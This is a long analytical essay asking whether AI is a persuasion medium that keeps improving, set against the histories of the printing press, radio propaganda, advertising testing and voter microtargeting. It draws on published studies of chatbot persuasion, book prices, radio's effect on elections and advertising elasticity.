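# AI as a medium whose power to persuade and inform keeps improving

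## The argument that AI is a moving target

A chatbot is an artificial intelligence (AI) program that answers people in ordinary language. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people converse with general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics. Writers who want to predict how chatbots will affect public life often look back to the printing press and radio. The comparison is imperfect because someone who opens a chatbot today may be talking to a different system from the one that answered last spring under the same name. Johannes Gutenberg's press was a modified wine press that printers worked by hand, according to the Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*. A printer who bought one had the same machine until he bought another.

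In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models argue with British adults about politics and measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale. The models included two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The August 2024 release moved opinion by 8.6 points on average, and the March 2025 release by 11.8. One pair of releases cannot establish a trend, but it does show that releases with the same product name can differ in how persuasive they are.

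Some people conclude that history is a poor guide to AI altogether. They argue that societies got used to print and radio because those media changed slowly enough, and that AI will change too fast for people to adjust.

### Lessons from print, and the objection to them

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, looks to print for "guideposts" in Brookings' *Gutenberg’s message to the AI era* (2024). Presses had spread too widely for anyone to control the machines, so in 1515 Pope Leo X tried to control what they printed by forbidding any book that lacked the Church's approval. Wheeler calls this ham-handed but agrees with the underlying reasoning, and thinks a government that cannot dictate the behaviour of thousands of AI models can still oversee their effects. Jeff Jarvis, a journalist and media theorist, draws a gentler lesson from print in the World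 Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*. Early readers distrusted print because anybody could publish a pamphlet. Later it became boring, and Jarvis thinks a technology becomes important at that point, because people accept it and no longer see it as technology. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* starts with Filippo de Strata, a monk near Venice who denounced the press to the Doge in the early 1470s, and argues that opponents of new technology rarely win.

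These writers know that technologies change. Jarvis mentions the steam-powered presses of the 1800s and says that history is no "carbon copy". Wheeler predicts that AI-driven change will never again be as slow as it was in early 2024. His advice to watch effects might still hold if he is right, since it depends little on what the technology can do in a given year. Jarvis's lesson seems more vulnerable, because a technology that developers replace every few months has less chance to become boring.

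The best-known objector is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who makes two separate points in Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. The first is that the owner of a press decides what to print, whereas AI is starting to make such decisions itself. The second is that today's AI is at its "amoeba stage", and he expects the equivalent of a T. rex by 2040 or 2050. He had already said in 2023 that the pace of development "makes it so scary" (Fortune, 2023). Only the second point bears on whether AI is a moving target. An AI that made its own decisions would differ from a press even if it never improved, and a press whose powers doubled every year would be a moving target too.

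Harari adds that an AI "learns and changes by itself", and The Preamble's *The Next Enlightenment* makes a similar claim after recalling that people once feared radio and television and then adapted. The argument doesn't need this claim, which fits the GPT-4o case poorly because OpenAI changed that model, and users encountered the change just by continuing to use it.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that AI is hard to contain partly because it is "likely to hyper-evolve", according to a review from NDU Press (2025). Yet he also treats an older medium as a guide to AI, drawing a lesson from the Ottoman Empire's failed attempt to restrict print, as a review from Air University points out. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, describes a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI’s cognitive capabilities" beneath the swings of public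 opinion, in a passage that Glenn Lockwood excerpts from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei doubts social and political systems are mature enough for such power. Amodei sells this technology, so his word alone should not settle the matter. His claim is also about cognition in general, and AI may or may not become more persuasive as its cognitive capabilities improve.

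### The terms

A medium is a means by which messages reach people, such as print, radio, a feed of recommended posts or a chatbot. Chatbots are unusual among media because they also compose the messages they carry. Harari notes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the printing press could copy the Bible but could not write new commentaries on it.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, whether or not the means are fair. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by the method used rather than the outcome. A system persuades rationally if it relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulates if it exploits cognitive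 biases or misrepresents information. In one of the paper's examples, an AI gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and the person later develops an eating disorder. The persuasion was rational even though the outcome was harmful. Scaring an anxious person into the same diet would be manipulation even if the diet did them good.

The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is not always clear in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that a rational argument veers into manipulation when it uses terminology the listener cannot understand. They also count cherry-picking among the features that contribute to persuasive harm, although the chosen facts may all be true. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. A wider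 sense that includes manipulation suits experiments better, because an opinion score measures whether somebody's mind changed, not whether the reasons were good.

Researchers have to check the accuracy of a model's reasons separately from their persuasiveness. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by the models and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. It therefore helps to use a separate term, epistemic capability, for how well a system finds, checks and explains what is true. A new model could improve in persuasion and get worse in epistemic capability, or the reverse.

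A developer's successive releases, each replacing the last, are its model generations. One generation may differ from the next in scale, which is the amount of computation that went into training. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The usual estimate for a language model is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learned from. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, comes out at about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The models in the 2025 study ran from 7.2 × 10²¹ to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶.

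Generations can also differ in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. Post-training can make a model terser or more likely to cite evidence without changing its scale. The two GPT-4o releases are thought to be the same scale, and Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between them to post-training.

### How an experiment yields an effect in percentage points

The persuasive effect of a message is the average difference in attitude or behaviour between people exposed to it and a control group, usually given in percentage points (pp). Suppose six people rate the statement "Britain should build more nuclear power stations" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A coin toss splits them into two groups of three, and each group happens to average 50.

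The first three then talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement, and afterwards give ratings of 62, 40 and 78, an average of 60. The other three chat with an AI about a neutral topic and give ratings of 55, 31 and 70, an average of 52. Hackenburg and colleagues used this kind of control in 2026, with ChatGPT-4o as the AI.

Persuasive effect = 60 − 52 = 8 pp

The persuaded group rose by 10 points, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument. People's answers may change a little when they answer the same question twice. Subtracting the control group's average change removes this effect and leaves 8 points. With six people, chance alone could easily produce a difference that large, so a real study needs hundreds or thousands of participants.

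An average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that a few people moved a long way and the rest didn't move at all. It does not mean that eight people in a hundred changed sides. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer while still preferring white wine.

Percentage points are also easy to confuse with percentages. In the 2025 study, models told to rely on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Both "27% more persuasive" and "2.3 points more persuasive" describe that difference accurately, but most readers would think the first was a much bigger result.

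### Four things that can improve

People who say a medium has improved may mean that the device got better. A steam press prints faster than a hand press, and a new model may reason or write better than the one it replaces.

They could also mean that the medium got cheaper or reached more people, even if the device itself didn't change. Wheeler writes that within half a century of Gutenberg's first press, every major European city had its own printers. For AI, Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. The cost per persuaded voter falls when messages become either cheaper to deliver or more convincing, so a lower cost alone doesn't show which has happened.

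AI can also become more persuasive as people get better at using it. Instructing the models to rely on facts raised their effect by 2.3 points without a new model. Human persuaders can improve their skill too, but the gains are less certain. In the 2026 study, 43 elite debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what an AI would have said in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

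Lastly, the medium might have a greater effect on one person per exposure. Experiments that report results in percentage points measure this effect, and it is the kind of improvement that worries people most about AI. Measuring improvement this way only makes sense if the exposures are comparable. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message written by GPT-4o, but the conversations in that study averaged nine minutes, and reading 200 words takes about one. Comparing this year's chatbot with last year's leaflet would not separate the effect of the persuader from the effect of a longer exposure.

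A lot of disagreement about print and AI may come from switching between these meanings. One person could be right that the press kept changing, thinking of steam and cheap paper, and another could be right to reply that a steam-printed page was no more convincing than a hand-printed one.

### The argument in four premises

With the terms in place, the argument runs like this:

1. The printing press and radio had roughly fixed capabilities once they existed.
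2. Societies adapted to them because the target was stable.
3. AI capability rises with each model generation.
4. AI may surpass human persuaders.

Therefore, lessons from earlier media do not carry over to AI.

Adaptation here means changes in habits, institutions and laws that reduce the harm a medium does or increase its benefit. The argument also assumes, though its supporters often don't say so, that adaptation takes longer than a model generation lasts. Saanya Ojha does say so in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, writing that education systems adapt over decades while AI capabilities compound on product cycles of months. If people could adjust within months, rising capability would do little to weaken the historical lessons.

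The premise about surpassing human persuaders would matter even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. A machine that argued better than any person would still be new, because readers and listeners built up their defences against human speakers.

The argument could become impossible to refute, because someone can answer any historical precedent by imagining a future AI powerful enough to be an exception. Stating in advance what would count against each premise would help avoid this.

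The claim that the press and radio had fixed capabilities would be wrong if either improved substantially, in the way the argument says AI is improving, while people were still learning to live with it. If the worry about AI is how strongly each exposure affects a person, faster presses alone do not refute the claim. There are no randomised experiments on sixteenth-century readers, so historians have to infer early print's effect on each reader from indirect evidence.

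The claim that societies adapted because the medium was stable is harder to test, because it is about causes. A reader commenting at Transformer gives the intuition behind it, that innovation used to be slow enough for people to grow accustomed to "a constant level of technology for an entire lifetime". A society that adapted well to a medium while it was changing would be a direct counterexample. A stable medium that people never adapted to would be weaker evidence against the claim, since it would show only that stability is not enough. Institutions might also explain the adaptation. Harari himself argues in the Noema interview that truth wins out only where people build institutions to find and promote it, such as universities, newspapers and courts. If those institutions were what helped societies adapt, stability may have mattered mainly because it gave people time to build them.

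Researchers can test the claim that AI capability rises with each generation by running the same experiment on several generations of models, using the same issues and similar participants. If the persuasive effect stayed flat or fell, that would refute the claim for persuasion, even if the newer models were better at mathematics or programming. Epistemic capability would need separate measurements.

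The word "may" makes the premise about surpassing human persuaders vague. Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI beat expert humans in text conversation, so anyone who denies the premise has to dispute that result or argue that text conversation is the wrong test. Those who assert it should specify which humans AI is supposed to beat, through which channel, and at changing what. Evidence that arguments can move a person only so far, and that skilled humans already come close to that limit, would count against the more dramatic versions of the premise.

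## How far the printing press and radio stood still

For about 350 years the printing press barely changed, so it is nearly accurate to say that the machine's capabilities were fixed in that period. *A Short History of the Printing Press* (1902), by Robert Hoe, whose family firm built presses, dates the first recorded improvement to about 1620, when an Amsterdam printer steadied the screw and added a better lever. Hoe also reports that in 1798 the Earl of Stanhope had a press made with an iron frame instead of a wooden one. Neither change made printing much faster. History of Information's *Friedrich Koenig Invents the Steam-Powered Platen Press* puts the output of a hand press at 200 to 250 copies an hour from the late fifteenth century to the start of the nineteenth.

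### Cheaper books from the same press

The price of books was falling the whole time. It dropped by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, according to Dittmar (2011), *Information Technology and Economic Change*. Using a longer series, Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold later reported in LSE Business Review that prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, which over a hundred years leaves a book at about 9% of its original price. Some of the fall came from plainer books. After adjusting for format, illustration and content, they found a fall of 1.7% a year, which leaves about 18%. Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change* (2019) uses their figures to show that 200 pages cost weeks of pay before printing and eventually much less than one day's.

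The starting point of the fall in book prices is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* notes that the English series has only 32 price quotes from before 1450, and that the fall may continue an earlier one that began when paper replaced parchment. But the prices of printed books kept falling after 1450, which is what matters here.

Books became much cheaper even though the press was no faster, partly because printers competed. Dittmar and Seabold found that when one more printing firm opened in a city, book prices there fell by 25%. Firms could not enter freely at first, because the knowledge needed to cast movable type stayed semi-secret for nearly a century. The earliest known published instructions date from 1540. Larger print runs and better papermaking also lowered costs. In *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, Buringh and Van Zanden (2009) think that lower prices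 and higher literacy probably explain why book production rose after the mid-fifteenth century.

Printers also changed what they sold. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025), the Stanford economist Qiyi Charlotte Zhao argues that printing pushed publishers towards shorter and simpler books for poorer and less literate readers. Almost all the earliest printed books were in Latin, but by the late 1500s both popular and scholarly books appeared in everyday languages. This mostly widened print's reach, since someone who knew no Latin could read a German pamphlet. It may also have increased the effect on each reader, since plain text probably persuades an unpractised reader more than difficult text does. If so, that gain came from writers and publishers learning to use the press rather than from improvements to the machine.

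### Steam, rotary presses and Linotype

The printing press began to improve quickly in the nineteenth century. Friedrich Koenig, a German inventor working in London, first printed with steam power in April 1811. *The Times* adopted one of his later designs in 1814 and announced it to readers in an article that Hone Archive's *Every-Day Book* reproduces.

Koenig's machines still carried the type on a flat bed, which had to slide back and forth for every sheet. Richard Hoe, a New York manufacturer, fixed the type to a revolving cylinder, and the National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Richard Hoe* dates the first of these rotary presses to 1847. Workers fed them by hand, one sheet at a time, and according to the Skyscraper Museum they printed on only one side. The web press of the 1870s printed from a continuous roll of paper, so workers no longer had to feed in single sheets. The Grolier Club's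 *Scaling & Persisting* covers these machines up to 1900.

| Date | Machine | Output per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 1450–1800 | Hand press | 200–250 copies | History of Information |
| 1811 | Koenig's first steam press | 800 sheets | History of Information |
| 1814 | Koenig's press at *The Times* | 1,100 sheets | Hone Archive |
| 1824 | The same, after improvements | 2,000 sheets | Hone Archive |
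| 1847 | Hoe's rotary press | 8,000 papers | National Inventors Hall of Fame |
| c. 1856 | Ten-cylinder rotary press | Up to 20,000 sheets, one side | Skyscraper Museum |
| 1876 | Hoe's web press | 15,000 papers, both sides | Grolier Club |
| 1900 | Hoe's octuple press | 192,000 four-page papers | Grolier Club |

The 1814 figure comes from the newspaper itself; Hoe gives 800. The units differ from row to row, so the table cannot be used to calculate an exact growth rate. Still, a hand press printing 250 copies an hour would have to run day and night for more than a month to match one hour of the 1900 machine's output.

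Typesetting stayed slow for longer. A compositor in the 1880s still picked up each metal letter by hand, much as Gutenberg's workers had. The Linotype let an operator at a keyboard cast a whole line at once. *Introduction of the Linotype* gives its speed as 4,000 to 6,000 ems an hour (an em is a printer's unit of type area), compared with at most 1,000 by hand, and counts about 7,500 machines in use in the United States and Canada in 1904. With the machines, *The Age* in Melbourne cut its staff from 120 to 44, according to the Old Treasury Building, a museum in the city.

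These machines made print cheaper, faster and far more common. A large newspaper could sell about 4,000 copies a day in 1800 and two million by the end of the century. People also read more often, because someone who once saw an occasional pamphlet could now buy a paper every morning. Repetition may change minds even if each article is no more convincing than before. There is less reason to think the machines made a single article more convincing. Colour pictures and the growing skill of advertisers might have helped, but nobody ran the experiments that would settle it.

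### Radio's receivers and networks

Radio changed faster than print had. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) reports that Germany had practically no radio subscribers in 1924 and almost 5 million by the end of 1933. Good reception reached 31% of the population in 1927 and 70% in 1934. A third of households owned a set in 1934, and 65% by 1938, after the Nazi government had arranged mass production of a cheap receiver.

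In the United States, NBC launched its network in 1926 and CBS followed in 1927. They connected local stations by telephone line so that one speaker could address the whole country. Edwin Armstrong patented a practical form of frequency modulation (FM) in 1933, which removed much of the static from broadcasts. Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947, and pocket radios went on sale in 1954. Earlier sets were mostly limited to places with electricity, and more than 96% of German receivers in the 1930s needed mains power.

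Networks extended a speaker's reach, and the transistor made radio cheaper and added hours of listening. FM is the improvement most likely to have increased the effect of one message on one person, since people can't be persuaded by words they can't make out. But clearer sound probably did little to make a speech more persuasive to listeners who could already follow it through the static.

### Who controls the broadcasts

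Economists have measured radio's effect on voters, and Germany is the most instructive case because the political content changed abruptly while the equipment did not. Broadcasts were deliberately apolitical until 1929, when the Weimar government introduced political news that favoured it and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler took control of the stations after becoming chancellor on 30 January 1933. Nazi officials then appeared on the radio 28 times during the five-week election campaign, compared with four times in the previous ten years.

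Adena and colleagues compared Nazi votes in 958 districts with different access to radio. Access wasn't random, because wealthy cities had more listeners, so the researchers predicted each district's signal strength from the location and power of the transmitters. They also followed the same districts from one election to the next, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between districts, such as a long history of voting for the left. Finally, they checked that radio access did not predict outcomes from before political broadcasting began.

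Radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed when control of the broadcasts changed hands. The researchers estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, so pro-government broadcasts reduced their share by 4.1 points. They estimate that without radio in early 1933 the party would have won 41.0% in March instead of 43.9%. That 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of what the party gained between November 1932 and March 1933. It is an average over the whole electorate, most of whom had no radio at home, so the effect on people who listened was probably larger.

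The study cannot fully separate the effect of radio from that of the street violence and emergency decrees the Nazis also used in 1933. If intimidation happened to be worse in places with good reception, some of its effect would be wrongly attributed to radio. This objection is weaker for the 1930 result, which runs in the opposite direction.

Radio's power to persuade in the 1930s also depended on the audience. Once the Nazis were in power, antisemitic broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of antisemitism, measured partly by pogroms during the Black Death. In places without that history, the broadcasts reduced denunciations.

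The American evidence concerns one unusually gifted speaker, Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit. He had supported Franklin Roosevelt and then turned against him, mixing populism with antisemitism for an audience of 30 million a week. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang 2021) studies his effect on the 1936 presidential election. Hills block radio waves, so otherwise similar places could receive Coughlin's programme at very different strengths, and Wang used this variation to isolate the effect (Wang 2020, working paper). He says in the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure cut Roosevelt's vote share by roughly 4% of its average. Roosevelt won about 61% of the national vote, so this is between two and three percentage points. The effect was larger among Catholics, and it persisted after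 Coughlin left the air.

Wang also calculates a persuasion rate, which is roughly the share of listeners who changed their vote among those there was still a point in persuading:

Persuasion rate = (change in vote share ÷ change in share exposed) ÷ share not already convinced.

Suppose Coughlin's programme reaches an extra 10% of a county, Roosevelt's vote share falls by 1.7 percentage points, and 60% of people would otherwise have voted for him. The persuasion rate is then (1.7 ÷ 10) ÷ 0.60, or about 28%. These inputs are invented, but 28% is Wang's estimate for Coughlin. He compares it with 11% for Fox News and a usual range of 6 to 20% for news media.

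Father Coughlin, a priest on 1930s radio, seems to have persuaded a larger share of his available audience than a cable television channel did some sixty years later, with colour pictures and much better equipment. The two estimates come from different elections and audiences, so they can't show that media became less persuasive, but they do count against assuming that a more advanced device persuades each person more. Coughlin's talent and his standing as a priest among Catholics may explain more of his influence than the technology does.

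### The Martian panic

The most famous evidence for radio's power over its listeners is much weaker. On 30 October 1938 CBS broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion partly through fake news bulletins. The next day, newspapers reported a national panic. But the ratings company C. E. Hooper had telephoned about 5,000 households that evening, and only around 2% said they were listening to Welles. The psychologist Hadley Cantril supported the reports of a panic in a 1940 book, but he relied heavily on interviews with 135 people, most of whom his team had chosen because the programme had upset them.

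The 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds* frightened some listeners, but there is little sign that they fled in large numbers. Newspapers were losing advertising to radio and had a reason to make it look dangerous. Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, also had a reason to exaggerate radio's influence when he claimed that the party could not have taken power without it. Adena and colleagues quote a historian, Zimmermann, who thinks such boasts misled later scholars into believing that the propaganda worked. They estimate an effect of a few percentage points, which is enough to matter in a close election but far smaller than Goebbels's claim suggests.

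### How long adaptation took

Governments tried to control print long before they found rules that lasted. Pope Leo X banned unapproved books about 65 years after Gutenberg's first press. In 1557 the English Crown chartered the Stationers' Company, a guild of printers and booksellers, and gave it the power to seize unlicensed books. An Act of 1662 required official approval before publication, but Parliament let that system lapse in 1695. The Statute of Anne took effect in 1710 and gave authors an exclusive right to their new books for 14 years, with another 14 if they were still alive. William Caxton had opened England's first press in 1476, so the country took 234 years to adopt a copyright law, even though the machine hardly changed in that time.

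Newspaper norms developed while printing technology was improving quickly. In the early nineteenth century, American parties openly subsidised papers that supported them. The expectation that reporters should separate news from opinion spread later in the century, as rotary presses and Linotype machines made printing faster, and the American Society of Newspaper Editors wrote it into a code in 1923. Faster printing may even have helped the norm spread, because a publisher who wants to sell a paper to everyone in a city has less reason to favour one party.

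American radio law came even faster. Regular commercial broadcasting began in 1920, and by 1926 stations were interfering with each other's signals because a court had ruled that the government could not tell them which frequencies to use. In 1927 Congress passed the Radio Act, which created a commission to license stations according to "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Interference was an easy problem to agree on, since every listener could hear it and broadcasters wanted it fixed. It was harder to agree on what to do about propaganda. Coughlin built his audience on licensed stations and stayed on the air until 1940, the year after the broadcasters' own association restricted the sale of airtime to controversial speakers.

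Germany also responded quickly, with much worse results. Its government banned political broadcasts in 1926, reversed that policy in 1929, and put the regional stations under the interior ministry in the second half of 1932. A few months later Hitler inherited a centralised radio system. The speed of a response is evidently a poor guide to whether it will reduce harm.

### What is left of the first premise

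Print and radio both became more capable over time. Books got cheaper for more than a century, printing machines improved throughout the nineteenth century, and radio went from a novelty to a household object in about 15 years. The premise that their capabilities were fixed holds up better if it concerns only how strongly one message affects one person. None of the evidence shows that new equipment increased that effect, although there are few measurements and none exist for early print. The choice of speaker and message did change it, and in Germany that choice reversed radio's effect on the Nazi vote within weeks.

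The claim that societies adapted because the medium was stable is weaker. Newspaper norms and the Radio Act both arrived while the technology was changing rapidly, so people can evidently adapt to a medium that is still getting cheaper and reaching more people. But if the effect of each message stayed roughly constant, print and radio are not examples of a society adapting while that effect kept rising. A supporter of the argument can therefore accept this history and still say that AI would be the first medium whose messages keep growing more effective.

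## Advertising and voter targeting as crafts that improved by testing

Most improvements to print and radio were to the machines that carried messages, but advertisers worked on the message itself. For more than a century they have changed the words and pictures, counted how many people responded, and kept the versions that did best. If this made each advertisement steadily more effective, AI would not be the first means of persuasion that keeps improving.

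### From coupons to A/B tests

Mail-order firms could count the business an advertisement brought in, and the keyed coupon let them compare one advertisement with another. The advertiser offered a free sample or catalogue and printed a slightly different return address on each version, such as "Dept. A" or "Dept. B". The departments didn't exist, but the clerk opening the mail could tell from the address which advertisement had produced the reply. Suppose each version costs $200 to run, and A brings in 400 coupons while B brings in 250. A reply costs 50 cents with A and 80 cents with B, so the advertiser drops B and writes a new version to test against A.

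Claude Hopkins, an American copywriter, built his book *Scientific Advertising* (1923) around this method. He told advertisers to try a campaign in a few towns before paying for a national one, and to judge it by the cost of winning a customer rather than by taste. He claimed that a new headline alone often multiplied replies five or ten times, though he sold advertising for a living and so had reason to pick impressive examples. Keyed coupons could also mislead, because readers of one newspaper might be richer or keener on free samples than readers of another. Split runs largely solved this problem by printing two versions of an ad in alternate copies of the same issue, so that similar people saw each one.

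Companies that sold through shops often had no coupons to count, and many turned to copy testing. Researchers such as Daniel Starch went through a magazine with its readers, page by page, and asked which advertisements they had noticed and how much of each they had read. Television researchers later telephoned viewers the day after a commercial aired to ask what they remembered. These tests were useful, but they measured attention and memory, and people can remember an advertisement without buying the product.

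In an online A/B test, a server sends each visitor to version A or version B at random and logs who clicks or buys. If 100 of 10,000 visitors click on A and 130 of 10,000 click on B, the difference is 0.3 percentage points. That is about twice its standard error (0.15 points), so chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 20. The company then adopts B and tests it against a new version, C. A busy website can finish a test in an afternoon, while Hopkins had to wait for the post.

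Few of the ideas that companies test this way make much difference. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, cite an analysis of 4,964 website design experiments in which the average effect was practically zero (−0.001 standard deviations), with a spread of 0.043. Designers' ideas were therefore about as likely to do harm as good, and companies gained from testing by keeping only those that helped.

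### Whether advertisements came to sell more

Economists usually measure the power of advertising by its elasticity:

Advertising elasticity = percentage change in sales ÷ percentage change in advertising.

Assmus, Farley and Lehmann (1984) collected 128 statistical models of advertising and sales and found an average short-term elasticity of 0.22, meaning that 10% more advertising raised sales by about 2.2%. Some customers respond later, and in the average model 46.8% of the effect carried over from each period to the next. Adding up the effect over all periods gives a long-term elasticity of 0.22 ÷ (1 − 0.468), or about 0.41.

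*How Well Does Advertising Work?* (Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch, 2011) repeated the exercise with 56 studies from 1960 to 2008 and found much lower average elasticities, 0.12 in the short term and 0.24 in the long term. It concluded that elasticity had declined over time. An earlier version of the work, *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (2011), used a slightly different set of estimates and called elasticity "relatively stable", so the decline may depend on which estimates the researchers included and how they analysed them.

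Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, argue that the falling averages come mostly from better methods. A small, noisy study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large. If researchers and journals favour significant results, the published noisy studies will overstate advertising's effect. Korkames and colleagues examined how estimates rise with their standard errors and estimated from this what a study with no sampling error would find.

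| Source | Short-term elasticity | Long-term elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Assmus and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Sethuraman and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Korkames and colleagues, simple average | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Korkames and colleagues, after correction | 0.0008 | 0.03 |

The last two rows use the same data, so weaker advertisements cannot explain the drop between them. Neither corrected figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The Marketing Science Institute's *How Well Do TV Ads Really Work?* describes a separate study that used Nielsen data to estimate elasticities for each brand. That study also found that advertising works less well than the published literature suggests.

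Advertising may have become slightly more effective. Korkames and colleagues estimate that its elasticity rose by 0.00004 a year. They say this adds up to 0.02 over 50 years, but the correct product is 0.002, and either figure is tiny. They also find that internet advertising has the highest elasticity of any medium, about 0.05 above the baseline in their preferred model. That advantage shrinks to 0.003 in a larger sample that includes advertising for whole product categories, so it is weak evidence that online testing made advertisements more persuasive.

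Elasticity is an awkward measure of skill because it captures how a little more spending changes a brand's sales. A company that already advertises heavily might have excellent advertisements and gain almost nothing by running them more often. Competitors also test their advertisements, so if two soap makers both become twice as persuasive, they may cancel each other out and sell the same amount of soap as before. Flat elasticities therefore can't prove that the craft stood still, though they show that its progress didn't produce ever larger gains for the firms paying for it.

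### Banner clicks and the audience's defences

The fall in clicks on banner advertisements is much harder to explain by better measurement. HotWired, the website of *Wired* magazine, ran some of the first banners in October 1994. One of them, for AT&T, asked readers whether they had ever clicked their mouse "right here", and by the usual account 44% of those who saw it clicked on it. Within a few years a rate of 1 or 2% was normal, and by the 2010s rates of about 0.1% or lower were common. Clicks are simple to count, so changes in method could account for only a small part of a fall that size.

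Some of the decline in clicks was probably novelty wearing off, since a banner was worth clicking in 1994 just to see what would happen. Clutter must have mattered too, because advertisements on the same page compete for attention. But people also seem to have learned what advertisements look like and stopped looking at them. In 1998 Jan Benway and David Lane asked people to find information on web pages, and people missed it when it was in something resembling a banner. Benway and Lane called this "banner blindness". Clutter doesn't explain that result very well, because people were searching for the information they missed.

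A click is still a poor measure of persuasion. Someone may ignore a banner for shoes and buy them a week later, or click on it by accident. The click rate mainly shows that audiences changed how they treated banners, within a few years and without any law requiring it.

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright had described this kind of learning in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). They argued that people gradually form beliefs about what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to respond. A customer may be flattered the first time a shop assistant says a coat suits him. Once he realises that assistants praise every coat, he learns nothing about this one from the compliment, and he may trust the assistant less. Friestad and Wright called this a change of meaning. They thought that people learn about tactics from friends and the news as well as from experience, so a whole society can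 grow wiser to a tactic over time. They didn't claim that people reject everything they recognise as persuasion. The customer may still buy the coat because it is warm.

Knowing about a tactic doesn't always protect people from it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which a pop-up warned some participants that a political advertisement had been tailored to their personality. The tailored advertisements kept their persuasive advantage. People probably learn much less from one pop-up than from years of dealing with salesmen, but the result is evidence against the hope that disclosure alone will produce the scepticism that Friestad and Wright describe.

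Under the model, persuaders could keep improving without having a larger effect, because audiences catch on to each tactic that works and persuaders need a new one. A modern advertisement might then be far more skilful than one of Hopkins's from 1923 but sell only about as well to modern readers as his did to readers of the time. This is difficult to distinguish from the possibility that advertisers never got much better at persuading, since nobody can test today's advertisements on readers who grew up before radio.

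### Finding the persuadable voter

Political campaigns worked on choosing the audience as well as the message. American states keep voter files, which list registered voters, their addresses and the elections they voted in, but not whom they voted for. Parties add consumer data and people's answers to canvassers, then use the voters whose preferences they know to predict those of the rest. Each voter gets one score for how likely they are to support the candidate and another for how likely they are to turn out.

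Barack Obama's 2012 campaign added a score for persuadability. Someone with no firm preference may be impossible to persuade, so the campaign needed to know whose views would shift if a volunteer called. According to the journalist Sasha Issenberg, it called randomly chosen voters, later surveyed both them and voters it had not called, and modelled which kinds of people had shifted. The campaign also tested its fundraising emails. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that for one message the staff tried many versions on small groups of supporters and projected that the best subject line would raise about $2.5 million and the worst about $400,000. Campaigns can learn much more easily from donations than from votes because donations arrive within hours and are easy to count.

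Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy, became notorious for claiming that it could tailor messages to voters' personalities. It obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to this, and worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 election. There is little public evidence that its personality profiles changed many votes. The UK's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known methods.

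Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested microtargeting under favourable conditions. They first showed policy advertisements to one group of Americans and used machine learning to predict which advertisement would work best on which sort of person. They then gave new participants either the advertisement predicted to suit them, the single advertisement that did best overall, or one chosen at random. Microtargeting beat the alternatives by 70% or more on average, although most of this advantage came from one of the two policies they studied. The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, where the targeting also decided which policy each person heard about.

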